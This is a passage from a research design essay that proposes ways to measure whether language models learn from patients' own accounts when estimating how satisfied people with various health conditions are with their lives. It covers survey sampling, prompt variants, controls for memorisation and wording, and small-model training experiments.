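For each condition, researchers would need to recruit insiders from a random sample of the population, because patient groups and online forums attract particular kinds of people. The insiders should all have lived with the condition for a minimum period, such as two years. The outsiders should be similar in age, sex, education and income, and should predict how satisfied people with the condition would say they are with their lives. If ratings vary as much as in the World Values Survey, 200 insiders per condition would give the difference between two groups a standard error of about 0.23 points. That is precise enough to measure a gap of 2 points, but not one of half a point.

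The outsiders' predictions also have to be recent. In *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, which uses interviews from 2023, anxiety and depression affect the public's values more than they did in the 1990s. The newer questionnaire may explain part of the change, but the public may also take mental illness more seriously now. If a model were compared with predictions from the 1990s, it might seem to correct outsiders' misjudgments when it was only repeating what outsiders think today.

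Researchers would then ask the model, as an adviser, to estimate the insiders' average rating, and would also average many of its answers under a persona prompt. The two figures could differ a good deal. Gemma's very low score for disabled people, for example, came from a persona prompt, and the model might have given a higher figure as an adviser.

Each version would run with and without first-person accounts in the prompt. The accounts should come from randomly selected insiders in the survey, with any ratings removed so that the model can't copy the answer. A group of outsiders should read the same accounts for a human comparison.

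| Without accounts | With accounts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near insiders' ratings for both conditions in a pair | Little change | The model already had the information |
| Near outsiders' predictions | Moves towards insiders, up for one condition and down for the other | The model can use testimony but had not learned enough from it in training |
| Near outsiders' predictions | Rises for both | Any personal story makes the model more positive |
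| Near outsiders' predictions | Little change | The model gives testimony little weight |

A model that gives accurate ratings without accounts may still respond badly to them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three models simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 approaches to changing people's views and behaviour on climate change. The models' errors were only 7% larger than those of standard statistical methods in predicting individual answers, but more than twice as large in estimating how much each approach changed people's answers. Adding answers from similar people to the prompt made the individual predictions more accurate but the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. The parallel is loose, because those models were predicting other people's reactions, not revising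 their own estimates. Still, the result is a reason to score the change that accounts produce separately, and not to choose a prompt just because its ratings look realistic.

### Ruling out other explanations

A model could also score well without having learned from any patient if it had memorised Kahneman's list of exceptions to the general lesson that people adapt. A model that had memorised only the general lesson would raise its estimates for depression and unemployment too, and score near 0. The prompt should therefore mention each condition only in passing, as in the task about the ten neighbours, and some pairs should consist of little-studied conditions.

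The wording also needs to vary. Researchers could use both everyday and medical names for each condition, and sometimes reverse the scale so that 0 is the best score, which would expose a model that tends to give high numbers regardless of what they mean. In their experiment, Li and Ji edited messages by paraphrasing them, removing their persuasive force or reversing it. The same edits would work on the accounts. A paraphrase should barely change the model's estimate, and an account rewritten to describe an unhappy life should lower it.

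Researchers could find out where politeness comes from by giving the same pairs to a pretrained model and to the assistant built from it. Both could complete a survey report that stops just before the average rating. If the two had the same learning score but the assistant's estimates were all a point higher, post-training probably added the politeness, and whatever the model had learned from testimony came from pretraining. If the assistant's learning score were lower, post-training had weakened a distinction that the pretrained model made.

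None of this would prove that insiders' text caused a good score, because nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text large models are trained on. Researchers could test that directly by training small models. They could invent two diseases, as Walsh and Ayton invented piciloma, and write outsiders' text that describes both as equally bad. In the insiders' text, people with one disease would mostly be content and people with the other mostly miserable. The researchers would train several models on the same total amount of text, with insiders' text making up 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of it.

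If a model blends its sources in proportion, its learning score should equal the insiders' share of the text, because the outsiders' prediction is the same for both diseases and cancels out. A model trained on 10% insider text should score about 0.1. A score of 0.4 would mean that the model weighted insiders four times as heavily as their share of the text, and a score near 0 would mean that the insiders' text had little effect. Small models might weight their sources differently from large ones, so researchers should repeat the experiment at several sizes to see whether the score rises or falls as models grow.
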